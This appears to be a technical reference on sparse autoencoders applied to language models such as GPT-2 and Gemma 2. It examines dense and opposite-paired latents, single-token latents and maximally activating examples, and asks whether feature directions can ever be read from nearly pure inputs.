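The position test used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, and latents for position in the whole text occur throughout the model. A model plausibly needs this information at every token, for example to predict when a sentence will end.

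The *context-binding* latents respond to different things in different texts. One pair of opposite latents in layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and had a second language model judge which of the two topics the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when it had examples from the same text, but 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. If the direction does work as a register for the current topic, it has no fixed meaning, so it doesn't fit the usual idea of a feature as one property with one direction.

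The entropy latents lie in a part of the activation that hardly affects which next token the model predicts, although it accounts for much of the activation's length. At layer 25, about 40% of dense latents are of this kind. Removing one such latent's direction changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly they spread probability over possible next tokens) far more than removing the directions of randomly chosen latents. Freezing a step that rescales activations to a standard size made the effect much smaller, which suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust how confident its predictions are.

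Also at layer 25, 114 latents mainly raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter. Of these, 21 are dense, which is 20% of all dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents in total. The word-class test works for many dense latents in early layers, with an AUC of about 0.8. Only one pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, and other latents have little to do with even the top five, although *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, had earlier linked dense latents to the directions of greatest variance.

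Together the six tests account for fewer than half of the dense latents, and the evidence for those latents varies in strength. The interventions on entropy and context show that the model uses those directions, but a correlation with position shows only that the activations contain that information.

### Opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder weights by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent, so two exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, score above 0.9. The pattern appears in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The earlier workshop paper on high-frequency latents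 reports that the two latents in a pair are never active together.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains why an SAE would do this. He solved the case where each activation is a single number and the SAE has nonnegative scores with a penalty on their total. The best such SAE never needs more than two latents. When the penalty is small, the bias is at the median, and one latent is active for values above it and another for values below. If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, that value is the median and no inputs fall below it, so one latent is enough.

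For example, suppose a quantity is spread evenly from −5 to 5. With the bias at 0, two latents have an average total score of 2.5. With the bias at −5, a single latent could represent the whole range, but its average score would be 5 (this report's calculation). The penalty therefore favours two latents, even though the quantity varies along one line in the network.

So the pairing is a property of SAEs. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows a latent to be positive or negative, so one latent can cover both halves of a line. The number of latents, their exact directions and the percentage of tokens on which they are active also depend on the SAE. The dense-latent study supports only the conclusions that the network's activations vary along certain directions on a large share of tokens, and that the network uses at least some of this variation.

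Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. Chen and Batson examined the 10 densest features in a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the computations of a model's layers rather than its activations. They found plausible interpretations for six, including content words, newlines and commas, but no opposite pairs. The two features with the most complementary meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a similarity of only −0.14. This is a loose comparison with SAEs because, as Chen and Batson note, opposite representations need not lead to opposite transformations.

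### Why a signed quantity prevents purity

Suppose a token's position in its sentence has strength s along a direction u, with s negative near the start and positive near the end. The additive model allows only nonnegative strengths, so it needs two features, u with strength s when s is positive and −u with strength −s when s is negative. One of them is active unless s is exactly zero, so a token whose only other active feature is "Tuesday" has two active features. The position features can still have pure inputs, on tokens where no other feature is active, but a second quantity of the same kind would rule those out.

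Replacing the pair with one signed latent doesn't help, because that latent is active on almost every token. Some SAEs already have single latents like this. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents that are active on more than 90% of tokens.

An L0 count can understate how many features are active. If two opposite position latents are each active on 30% of tokens, neither is active on the other 40%, so the count includes no position feature for those tokens, even though a strength below the threshold isn't zero. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured position along the latent's direction instead of using the latent's score, because they expected the direction to carry the information whether or not the threshold is reached.

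Even going by the SAE's activations, few tokens at layer 25 would have no active dense latents. Each of the roughly 105 dense latents is active on more than 10% of tokens, so the average token has more than 10 of them. If they formed 52 independent pairs, with each latent active on just 10% of tokens and never at the same time as its partner, none would be active on about one token in 110,000 (also this report's calculation). Dense latents also often co-occur with other latents, which matters for methods that don't rely on pure inputs.

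### Subtracting the mean

A fixed background, like the torso of the stick figures, can be included in b, but position varies between tokens, so subtracting the mean activation doesn't remove it. If s is spread evenly from −5 to 5, its mean is 0, and the subtraction leaves every token's position strength unchanged. Choosing another value for b only changes which tokens have a strength of zero. Even after a fixed background is removed, "Tuesday" is not exactly pure, except on tokens where s equals the chosen value.

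Inputs can still be nearly pure after centring if the remaining variation is small. As an illustration, suppose that "Tuesday" has strength 5 and must supply 95% of the total strength. Position can then have a strength of at most 5/19, or about 0.26, which is true of one token in 19. With ten independent quantities of the same size, fewer than one token in 6 trillion would qualify. So whether near-pure inputs exist depends on how many quantities vary and how strong they are compared with the rare features. The dense-latent study doesn't measure this relative strength, but the entropy directions are evidence against near-pure inputs because they contribute so much to the activation's length.

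### Projecting out the dense subspace

Removing the dense subspace from every activation, as in the retraining experiment, is more thorough. This removes the variation as well as the mean, but it also removes the part of each rare feature that lies in the subspace.

The following example, constructed for this purpose, has three dimensions. Position varies along u = (0, 0, 1), and there are two rare features with directions of length 1:

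v_1 = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and v_2 = (0.64, 0.48, −0.6)

Their dot product is 0.512 − 0.36 = 0.152, so the angle between them is about 81 degrees. Projecting out u sets the third coordinate to zero and leaves (0.8, 0) and (0.64, 0.48). Both now have length 0.8, so their cosine similarity is 0.512/0.64 = 0.8 and the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The distance between them falls from 1.30 to 0.51. The projection doesn't reduce the noise in the first two coordinates, so that noise is now more likely to make one feature look like the other.

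An input with feature 1 at strength 5 and position at strength 3 has activation (4, 0, 3) + (0, 0, 3) = (4, 0, 6). With position at −3, the activation would be (4, 0, 0). After projection both become (4, 0), an exact multiple of the projected v_1. Only the projected activations are exactly pure, though, and a method that picks out this input recovers (0.8, 0) instead of the full v_1.

Projection also makes some pure inputs harder to find. A third feature in the direction (0.72, 0.24, 0.65) projects to (0.72, 0.24), which is the average of the projected directions of features 1 and 2. An input that contains only this third feature and position then looks like an equal mixture of the other two. It is no longer at a corner of the data, so a method that searches for corners would miss it.

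Projecting out position discards useful information only if position's strength has a limited range or is predictable. If position could have any strength on any token, the third coordinate of (4, 0, 6) would not help identify which rare feature is present. When the strength is limited or predictable, one can instead subtract the average activation of all tokens at the same position. For the input above, this average is close to (0, 0, 3) if the other features are rare and unrelated to position. Subtracting it leaves about (4, 0, 3), which is 5v_1, and the angle between the features stays at 81 degrees. This works for position because each token's position is known from the text. It would be much harder for a context-binding direction, whose meaning changes between texts.

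The loss in a real model may be smaller than in the example. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions per layer, and 105 latents span at most 105 of them. Projecting out these latents would remove, on average, at most 4.6% of the squared length of a feature with a random direction, and about half that if the latents form pairs. But features don't have random directions. For example, one dense latent at layer 25 is active on 14% of tokens and affects next tokens that start with "c", while a much rarer one affects tokens that start with "cu". Their directions probably overlap, so projecting out the first would remove part of the second.

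Projection also doesn't answer the counting argument, because it removes only the features above the 10% threshold. Each token may still activate many of the features below it. The study's retrained SAEs can't show whether this happens, because they are TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features per token (L0).

### Dense latents that the dictionary creates

Some dense latents do come from the SAE. An SAE that may use k latents per token can learn the k directions with the most variance and use all of them on every token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports solutions close to this for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They began to appear at k = 256 and were clear at k = 512, and the latents seemed noticeably less interpretable. High variance along a direction doesn't make it a separate feature, since many rare features can add up to the same variance.

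An SAE latent can also be active when its corresponding feature is absent. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) illustrates this with a score that is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. If an SAE sets only negative scores to zero, the low positive ones count as activity, so a pure input could have an L0 of 2 or more. Raising the threshold corrects the count without changing the activation, so this artefact affects purity only relative to the dictionary.

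Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to suppress dense latents during training. The usual L0 penalty depends only on the latents' average frequency, so it penalizes a few very frequent latents no more than many moderately frequent ones with the same total frequency. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for a layer of Gemma 2 9B, this removed most dense latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

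*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* leaves open whether its new penalty is an improvement, because the penalty might just split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. A reader objected in a comment that if the frequent latents are axes of a subspace the network uses, splitting them takes the dictionary further from the network's own features.

The same objection applies to purity. Suppose an SAE divides position into 20 ranges and has one latent for each. Each position latent is active on about 5% of tokens, so none is dense, but every token still activates one of them. The "Tuesday" latent is therefore never active alone in this dictionary either.

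## The case for near-pure inputs: latents that respond to a single token

Even if every token carries some information about its position, one feature could still supply nearly all of the activation. The best place to look for such an activation is the start of a language model's computation, when the model has only looked up a vector for the current token. Context can't yet have added features for the topic, the grammar or the end of a sentence.

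### Looking up a token

The model takes this vector from its *embedding* table, which has one row per vocabulary item. In GPT-2 Small, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. If a model adds nothing to the row, every "Tuesday" gives the same vector, so even billions of tokens of text give at most one distinct activation per vocabulary item. Gemma models start this way, since they only rescale the row and handle position later, inside attention (the step that moves information between tokens). In *add experimental embedding SAEs*, Aric contributed SAEs trained only on such rows.

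GPT-2 adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The layer 0 SAE for GPT-2 Small reads the sum of the two, before any attention, according to the page *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public SAEs. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* notes that adding each token vector to each position vector generates every possible input to this SAE. The SAE was trained on texts of 128 tokens, so there are 50,257 tokens × 128 positions, or about 6.4 million possible inputs. Some of its latents represent position, so even these inputs are not exactly pure. But the position vector is known and can be subtracted without the losses that come with projecting out a whole subspace.

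After attention, the number of possible activations grows quickly with position. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) points out that an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. If every text opens with the same marker, a vocabulary of T tokens therefore allows at most T^i distinct activations at the i-th position after it. For GPT-2, that is 50,257 at the first position and about 2.5 billion at the second. When a text is just the marker and one token, the activation at that token depends on that token alone in every layer. These *contextless* inputs are good candidates for near-pure inputs in the deeper layers.

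### Why one feature per token proves nothing

When there are few distinct activations, separability is easy to satisfy but uninformative. Pan and Gillis observe that data are always separable if each input counts as its own component. Here, V would be the embedding table, and each column of H would contain a single 1. Purity is informative only when there are far fewer features than distinct inputs.

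Suppose a vocabulary consists of 100 nouns in the singular and the plural, and each plural vector is the singular vector plus a fixed "plural" vector. A dictionary with one feature per token has 200 features, and every token is pure. But 101 features are enough, one for each noun and one for "plural". In this smaller dictionary, "dog" is still pure, but "dogs" contains two features. "Plural" never occurs alone, so separability fails.

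A search for inputs that are not mixtures of other inputs would miss this. If the 101 directions are linearly independent, the only way to build "dogs" from other tokens is with combinations such as "dog" plus "cats" minus "cat", which need a negative weight. All 200 tokens are therefore at corners of the data, and the search would return 200 apparently pure features. (This example was made up for this reference.)

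The GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 latents for 50,257 tokens, so almost half of the tokens could each have their own latent. A latent that responds to one token may therefore reflect the vocabulary more than anything the network has learned. *Dataset sensitivity in feature matching* mentions that SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights also learn mainly single-token latents, which may describe the text rather than the model.

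### Measuring single-token latents

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for such latents among 3.9 million latents from public SAEs. The SAEs belong to six language models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. For each latent, they took the 20 tokens with the highest activations and calculated two numbers:

gap = (v_1 − v_2) / v_1

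purity = (number of places taken by the most frequent word) / 20

Here v_1 and v_2 are the two highest activations. A latent counts as *single-token* if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token starts a word rather than continuing one. For example, if the two highest activations are 10 and 6 and "Manhattan" takes 14 of the 20 places, the gap is 0.4 and the purity is 0.7, so the latent passes. This kind of purity is a property of a row of H. A latent that passes is therefore selective, but its tokens may not be pure inputs.

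"Single-token" is also a loose description, because different forms of a word count as the same word. A latent for "follow" has a purity of 1.00, although it also responds to "follows", "followed" and "following". A latent for "Parks" has a purity of 0.64 and also responds to "parking" and "Recreation".

The gap threshold of 0.3 is less strict than Cho and colleagues suggest. They call it conservative because, in a model where the 20 activations are random, 99% of latents have a gap below 0.77, but that still allows many random gaps above 0.3. If the activations are drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, about 35% of random latents pass the threshold (this report's calculation). Much of the selection's strictness therefore comes from the purity threshold and the word requirement.

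In GPT-2 Small, 364 of the 294,912 latents (0.12%) pass all three tests. Of these, 331 (91%) are in layer 0, where they make up 1.35% of the latents. Cho and colleagues give the prevalence of single-token latents as 1.48%, but they divide the total for all 12 layers by the 24,576 latents of a single layer.

Without the word requirement, 4,227 latents pass. The additional ones respond to tokens with no leading space, such as fragments of words. A fragment can be a pure input just as a whole word can, so 364 is probably too low. With stricter thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, the number falls to 148.

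### Model size and SAE family

By the same measure, the reported prevalence falls to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. It is close to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs come from a different family, Llama Scope. Cho and colleagues report a 46-fold difference between the Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B SAEs, which they treat as a rough indication because the models and their training data also differ.

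The 46-fold difference seems to come from very few latents. One layer of the Gemma SAEs has 16,384 latents, so a prevalence of 0.14% corresponds to 23 of them. One layer of the Llama SAEs has 32,768, so one latent would give a prevalence 46 times lower. The paper doesn't state the counts of 23 and 1, but they match its percentages. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier 2026 paper covering 3.5 million latents in five models, also reports a ratio of about 46, but only for layer 0.

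Cho and colleagues also searched for these latents without using activations, by comparing each latent's direction with every row of the embedding table. A latent passes if its highest cosine similarity is above 0.2 and the gap between its two highest similarities is in the top 1% for its layer. They needed this test because the Llama Scope SAEs were converted from one type to another after training, which changed their activations.

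| Model | Latents | Found by activation | Found by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 425,984 | about 77 (0.02%) | 2,626 (0.62%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 688,128 | about 23 (0.003%) | 3,759 (0.55%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,048,576 | about 1 (0.0001%) | 2,872 (0.27%) |

(The percentages are shares of all latents. The counts found by activation are this report's inferences from the published percentages, and the total of 3,759 is the sum of the published counts for each layer.)

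When the search is by direction, the decline in prevalence from Gemma 2 2B to 9B almost disappears, and the difference between the SAE families shrinks from a factor of 46 to a factor of two. The true prevalence may still differ, because the test can select at most about 1% of the latents in any layer. Six of eight same-sized SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B have a measured prevalence of 0.92–0.99%, just below that limit. Neither search gives a reliable estimate of how common single-token latents are.

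### What "layer 0" means

"Layer 0" refers to different places in different models. In GPT-2, the layer 0 SAE reads the activation before the first block, when it contains only the token and position vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, it reads the activation after the first block, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise describes the Gemma 2 2B SAEs as reading the activation after each of the 26 layers.

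Cho and colleagues report that the prevalence of single-token latents in layer 0 falls from 1.35% in GPT-2 to 0.50% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.01% in Gemma 2 9B. But the first two figures aren't comparable, because GPT-2's layer 0 is a bare lookup and Gemma's is the output of a full block. GPT-2's layer 1 corresponds to Gemma's layer 0, and only 17 latents (0.07%) pass there. The 0.50% for Gemma 2 2B also matches the number of latents found by direction, while the GPT-2 figure comes from activations.

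In GPT-2, the drop from 331 latents to 17 fits the argument about lookups well, because single-token latents are most common where the model has only looked up its token, and most of them disappear after one block. About 87% of all latents in layer 0 have no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine similarity above 0.3, compared with 16% from layer 1 to layer 2. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the latents found by direction are spread over all layers.

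Latents that respond mostly to a few tokens are also common deep inside larger models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 30–78% of the latents ranked highest in a search for reasoning features had their activation concentrated on a small set of tokens, depending on the model, layer and text. Like the earlier findings, this one is about rows of H.

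### What else is active on the token

The strongest claim for near-pure inputs would be that when the "Manhattan" latent is active, few other latents are. Cho and colleagues report one result that might seem to support this. They found that for any two single-token latents, both are active on fewer than 0.1% of the tokens where at least one is. They conclude that these latents divide the vocabulary into regions that don't overlap.

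But this result almost follows from the definition, because a latent that responds only to "Manhattan" and one that responds only to "triangle" can hardly be active on the same token. The result also leaves out every latent that isn't single-token (24,245 of the 24,576 in layer 0 of GPT-2), and any of those could also be active on "Manhattan".

The average L0, the number of latents active per token, suggests that many other latents are active on a token that has its own latent. The GPT-2 SAE for layer 0 activates about 12 latents per token, even though each activation is the sum of just two vectors. The layer 0 SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents activates 41 on average, according to Neuronpedia. Some of these will be latents that are active on a large share of all tokens, like the dense latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. However, these averages partly reflect choices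 made in training, and they don't show how many latents are active on the particular tokens that have their own latent. In GPT-2, one latent could also supply most of the activation while the other 11 contribute very little.

A better measure of a latent's contribution is how closely its direction matches the token's own vector. For the single-token latents found by activation, the average cosine similarity with the embedding of their top token is 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other latents. A direction with cosine similarity c can reproduce at most c² of a vector's squared length, so a latent at 0.67 supplies at most 45%, and at least 55% must come from other latents or the SAE's fixed bias. To supply 95%, a latent would need a cosine similarity of about 0.97 (these calculations are not from the paper).

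This is a serious problem for the near-pure view because near-pure inputs should be easiest to find here. It isn't decisive, because the comparison uses the whole embedding, including anything that all embeddings share. That shared part belongs in b and doesn't count against purity. If it were perpendicular to the token-specific part and about 1.1 times as long, a latent that matched the token-specific part perfectly would still have a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the whole embedding. Some latents may also match much better than the average. To find out how many tokens are nearly pure, one would have to subtract the background and calculate each latent's share of what remains.

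### Removing single-token latents

Removing a latent is another way to estimate its contribution. If the latent supplies almost all of a token's activation, removing it should leave little more than the background, and the model should lose the information about which token it is processing.

Cho and colleagues ran this experiment on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens each, using latents they had found by direction. Wherever a latent was active, they replaced the activation x with x − h_i v_i and let the model continue. They then recorded the change in the *logit* of the latent's token (the model's score for that token coming next). As a control, they removed randomly chosen latents with a similar average strength.

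In 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls. So the latents affect the model's output in a way that is specific to their token, and the effect isn't just a result of their strength.

A statistically significant effect can still be tiny. For Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, the median change is −0.0024, which lowers the odds of the token by about 0.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is −0.37, which lowers them by about 31%. In Gemma 2 2B, the average effect is about 13 times as large in the last quarter of the layers as in the first, because latents in late layers act directly on the output, while those in early layers mainly disturb the layers between them and the output.

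The logit is also an indirect measure of purity, because it scores the next token, and the word after "Manhattan" is rarely "Manhattan" again. Their other test is more direct. It uses the *logit lens* to turn the activation at an intermediate layer into scores for every token, as if that layer were the model's last. It then compares the rank of the latent's token before and after the removal. A latent counts as "recovered" if the rank stays within twice its earlier value, with some leeway for tokens near the top. The term is misleading because the test uses the layer where the removal takes place, before the rest of the network could repair anything. A stable rank therefore shows that the remaining activation still contains information about the token.

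| Model and SAEs | Share of latents whose token keeps its rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, one layer | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma Scope | 62–71% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 96–98% |

The results for Llama Scope are hard to reconcile with near-pure inputs. Removing one of its latents often lowers the token's logit considerably, but the token keeps its rank almost every time, so other parts of the activation must also identify it. The Gemma Scope results suggest the same for most latents. The best support for near-pure inputs comes from GPT-2, where 73% of latents are hard to replace. However, the test counts a token as recovered even if it falls from rank 1,000 to rank 2,000, so a high share of recovered tokens could partly mean that the logit lens already ranked them poorly.

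The effect of a removal also depends on how the SAE was trained. For layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs of the same size that use k = 25, 50, 75 and 100 latents per token. The average change in the logit shrank steadily from −0.152 with 25 latents to −0.036 with 100, perhaps because an SAE that uses fewer latents represents more of the token with a single one. In JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer, the effect stayed at about −0.04 whether the average L0 was 14 or 95. How nearly pure a token looks can therefore depend on the choice of k.

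### Common tokens use several latents

In their work on *tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm studied more directly how SAEs reconstruct a token. They gave GPT-2 inputs containing only the beginning-of-sequence marker and one token, and recorded which latents became active. Each common token activated a small set of latents, not just one. The more often a token appeared in the training text, the fewer latents it activated and the more accurately the SAE reconstructed it.

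They say this happens because some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an SAE lowers its total error most by memorising the common ones. Common tokens get their own latents, while rarer tokens share latents with tokens of similar meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the latents in the public GPT-2 SAEs mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs. Both shares are far higher than Cho and colleagues' 0.12%, because Dooms and Wilhelm's estimates can include latents that respond to a dozen tokens or that are one of several for the same token.

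To keep latents free for more interesting features, Dooms and Wilhelm give the SAE a table with one vector w_t for each token t. The reconstruction becomes

x ≈ b + w_t + Σ h_i v_i

At the start of training, w_t, the table's entry for token t, is based on the activation of that token without context. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these SAEs reach the same accuracy as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents respond to any token without context, so the table now represents most of the token information.

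If w_t counts as a feature, every token has exactly one such feature by construction, which is trivial separability again. Treating w_t as a known background that can be subtracted, as with position, is more useful. The question is then whether features from *context* ever occur alone. The tokenized SAEs can't be used to answer this because most of them are TopK SAEs, and in one set each uses 30 latents on every token in addition to the table.

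Dooms and Wilhelm's results show how much of an activation comes from the token itself. They compared activations in running text with the activation that each vocabulary item produces without context. In every layer of the models they tested, the closest match was the actual token, or a variant that differed only in capitals or spaces, more than 20% of the time. That is far above chance with 50,000 or more candidates, but in many cases the context moved the activation closer to some other token.

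### One feature or a bundle of properties

A token without context is nearly pure if its vector represents one feature, but not if the vector represents separate features for properties such as spelling, word class and meaning. The counting argument depends on the features being separate.

A token can arguably be counted as one feature, because each row of the embedding table is a separate set of numbers that training can adjust without changing any other row. The row for "Tuesday" need not be a sum of directions it shares with "Monday" and "table". For a rare name, little information beyond the name itself may be useful to the model.

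Later layers, however, apply the same weights to every token. A rule such as "after a plural noun, expect a plural verb" is easier to implement if all plural nouns share a direction. *Bag of Dims*, by Nalagatla, gives evidence that tokens share this kind of structure. Nalagatla ran every vocabulary item by itself through four language models and stored one activation for each. He chose 175 categories, including animals, emotions, professions, grammar and code, with 50 example tokens for each. For every category, he found the dimensions whose sign best separated the examples from the rest of the vocabulary.

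Counting how many of these signs a token matches identifies the members of a category with an average AUC of 0.975 to 0.993, depending on the model. In each model, even the weakest category had a dimension that separated it better than 99% of random sets of 50 tokens. So a single contextless activation contains information about many properties.

This doesn't prove that each property is a separate feature. If words with similar meanings merely have similar vectors, an observer can read off the category "animal" even though the network has no feature for it. Nalagatla's intervention is stronger evidence. When he flipped a category's signs while the model was running, the model suppressed that concept, and flipping an unrelated set of dimensions had no such effect. The network therefore seems to use at least some of these shared patterns. Chanin and colleagues used a similar kind of intervention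 to find the "starts with S" direction in "short", which supports the same conclusion for spelling.

The word families of Cho and colleagues are another reason to count several features. One of their latents responds to "climbing", "climb", "climbed" and "climber". If it supplied almost all of the activation for each word, the four vectors would be nearly parallel and would differ mainly in length. A model has to continue "she climbed" differently from "the climber", and a difference in length isn't enough for that, so the vectors probably also differ in other directions.

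Words with a narrow use are the most plausible near-pure tokens. In layer 0 of GPT-2, about two thirds of the single-token latents are for words that rank between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and few are for very common words. For code and mathematics tokens such as "mathbf", results from two kinds of SAE agreed in 93% of matched cases on roughly how many later layers a removal affects, compared with 29% for function words. This agreement makes it less likely that the latents for code and mathematics tokens are products of one particular SAE, although it doesn't measure purity.

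Even if each of the 331 single-token latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 had a near-pure token, separability would also require near-pure inputs for the other 24,245 latents. Many of those respond to several different words or represent position, and position never occurs without a token.

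## Whether the inputs that activate a feature most are nearly pure

Single-token latents are a small part of most dictionaries. For other latents, the likeliest near-pure inputs seem to be the ones on which the latent is most active, since a very strong feature might outweigh everything else in the activation. Researchers routinely collect such inputs, though for a different purpose. (The calculations in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named.)

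### How researchers collect top examples

Researchers find a latent's *maximally activating examples* by running a large body of text through the model, recording the latent's score at every token, and keeping the highest-scoring tokens with the text around them. A person or another language model then guesses from these examples what the latent responds to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) collected such examples for SAEs trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and printed some from the top 20 texts for each latent. For one latent, every printed example mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

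This works as long as the top examples contain the feature, but to be pure examples they would also have to contain little else. A sentence about the bridge may be in the first person and come near the end of a travel blog, and the network may have a feature for each of these properties. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues averaged at most just under 300 active latents per token.

### Strength and share

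Researchers normally rank inputs by the strength h_i, but purity depends on the share of the activation that feature i supplies. Suppose all feature directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and 50 other features are active, each at strength 5. The squared length of the activation is then h_i² + 50 × 25, so feature i supplies h_i² / (h_i² + 1,250) of it. The square root of this share is the cosine similarity between the activation and v_i.

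| Strength of feature i | Share of squared length | Cosine similarity with v_i | Share of total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.14 | 2% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.27 | 4% |
| 40 | 56% | 0.75 | 14% |
| 108 | 90% | 0.95 | 30% |
| 154 | 95% | 0.97 | 38% |

At strength 40, the feature is eight times as strong as any of its 50 companions, but together they still contribute almost half of the activation's squared length. The feature would need a strength of about 108 for its direction to have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the activation. With 10 companions it would need 48, and with 300 it would need 263. To supply 95% of the total strength with 50 companions, the feature would need a strength of 4,750.

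Ranking by strength can also put a less pure input above a purer one. Apart from a bias and a scale factor that are the same for every input, an SAE computes a latent's score by multiplying the length of the activation by its cosine similarity with the latent's encoder direction. An activation of length 200 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 scores 60, while one of length 50 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores 45. The lower-ranked input is much closer to pure, with a share of 81% instead of 9%.

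This seems to affect real SAEs. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) replaced the length in the score with length to the power a, and learned a during training. The usual score has a = 1, and a = 0 ignores length. They trained both kinds of SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and looked at the latents in each that had no counterpart in the other. In the usual SAE, these latents were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest, compared with 4.7 times in the modified SAE. The top examples of such latents may rank highly mostly because their activations are long.

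The model makes little use of that length because most of its components rescale an activation before processing it. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping the directions of random pairs of activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. Training also produced a = 0.26 when all latents shared one value, and values no higher than 0.5 when each latent had its own. Length can still matter, since the usual SAE did better at classifying sentiment.

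One remedy is to scale all activations to the same length before training, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* does. In most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first token are more than ten times as long as the others, so without scaling they could dominate many rankings. With equal lengths, ranking by strength is close to ranking by cosine similarity. But a ranking only compares inputs with each other, so even the top input may be far from pure.

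### Averaging the top examples

The average of many top examples may be nearly pure even if no single example is. Suppose 100 examples each contain feature i at strength 40 and 50 other features at strength 5, and none of these other features appears in more than one example. In the average, feature i still has strength 40, but each of the 5,000 other features shrinks to 5/100 = 0.05. The combined squared length of the other features falls from 1,250 in each example to 5,000 × 0.05² = 12.5 in the average, and the cosine similarity with v_i rises from 0.75 to 0.996. If feature i had strength 10 instead, the similarity would still rise from 0.27 to 0.94. Averaging could therefore recover v_i almost exactly even when every input is impure.

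Companions that appear in every example don't shrink. With m examples, the cosine similarity is

h / √(h² + S + D/m)

where S is the squared length contributed by the companions that all examples share, and D is the squared length contributed, in each example, by those that differ. If 10 of the 50 companions are shared, S is 250 and D is 1,000. At strength 40, the cosine similarity is then 0.93 with 100 examples, and a million examples would hardly improve it. If a parent feature is always present at strength 40, it can never exceed 0.71, and the average settles on an equal mixture of the feature and its parent.

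Features that vary from token to token, such as position, fall between these cases. The average over the top examples includes each of these features at its mean strength. Subtracting the average activation of *all* tokens removes this contribution if the top examples come from typical positions, but not if the latent is mostly active at the ends of sentences. In general, a companion feature remains after the subtraction to the extent that it is stronger on the top examples than on other text.

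The subtraction also helps when feature directions aren't quite perpendicular, which is unavoidable in superposition. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the directions of 22 latents for words that start with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter. Their median cosine similarity is 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. If every pair of directions had a similarity of 0.14, the average of the 100 examples would have a cosine similarity of only 0.65 with v_i, instead of 0.996. At 0.008, it would be 0.88. Small overlaps matter because thousands of companions add up along the part that their directions share. But other tokens contain about the same amount of that shared part, so subtracting the overall average removes most of the error. The companions of a typical feature also probably overlap less than these 22 latents, which are closely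 related.

### Specific and misleading top examples

Strong activations tend to be more specific than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic makes up 25% of the tokens on which the latent is barely active and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of four latents fitted the latent's proposed description. The strong activations all fitted well, but the weaker ones fitted less closely. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions.

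Overlap between directions could explain part of this pattern. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. If 50 other features are active at strength 5, their overlap with a latent's direction shifts its score by around 0.7. That might produce a score of 1 when the feature is absent, but not a score of 40. A high score is therefore good evidence that the feature is present, but it doesn't show whether other features are also active.

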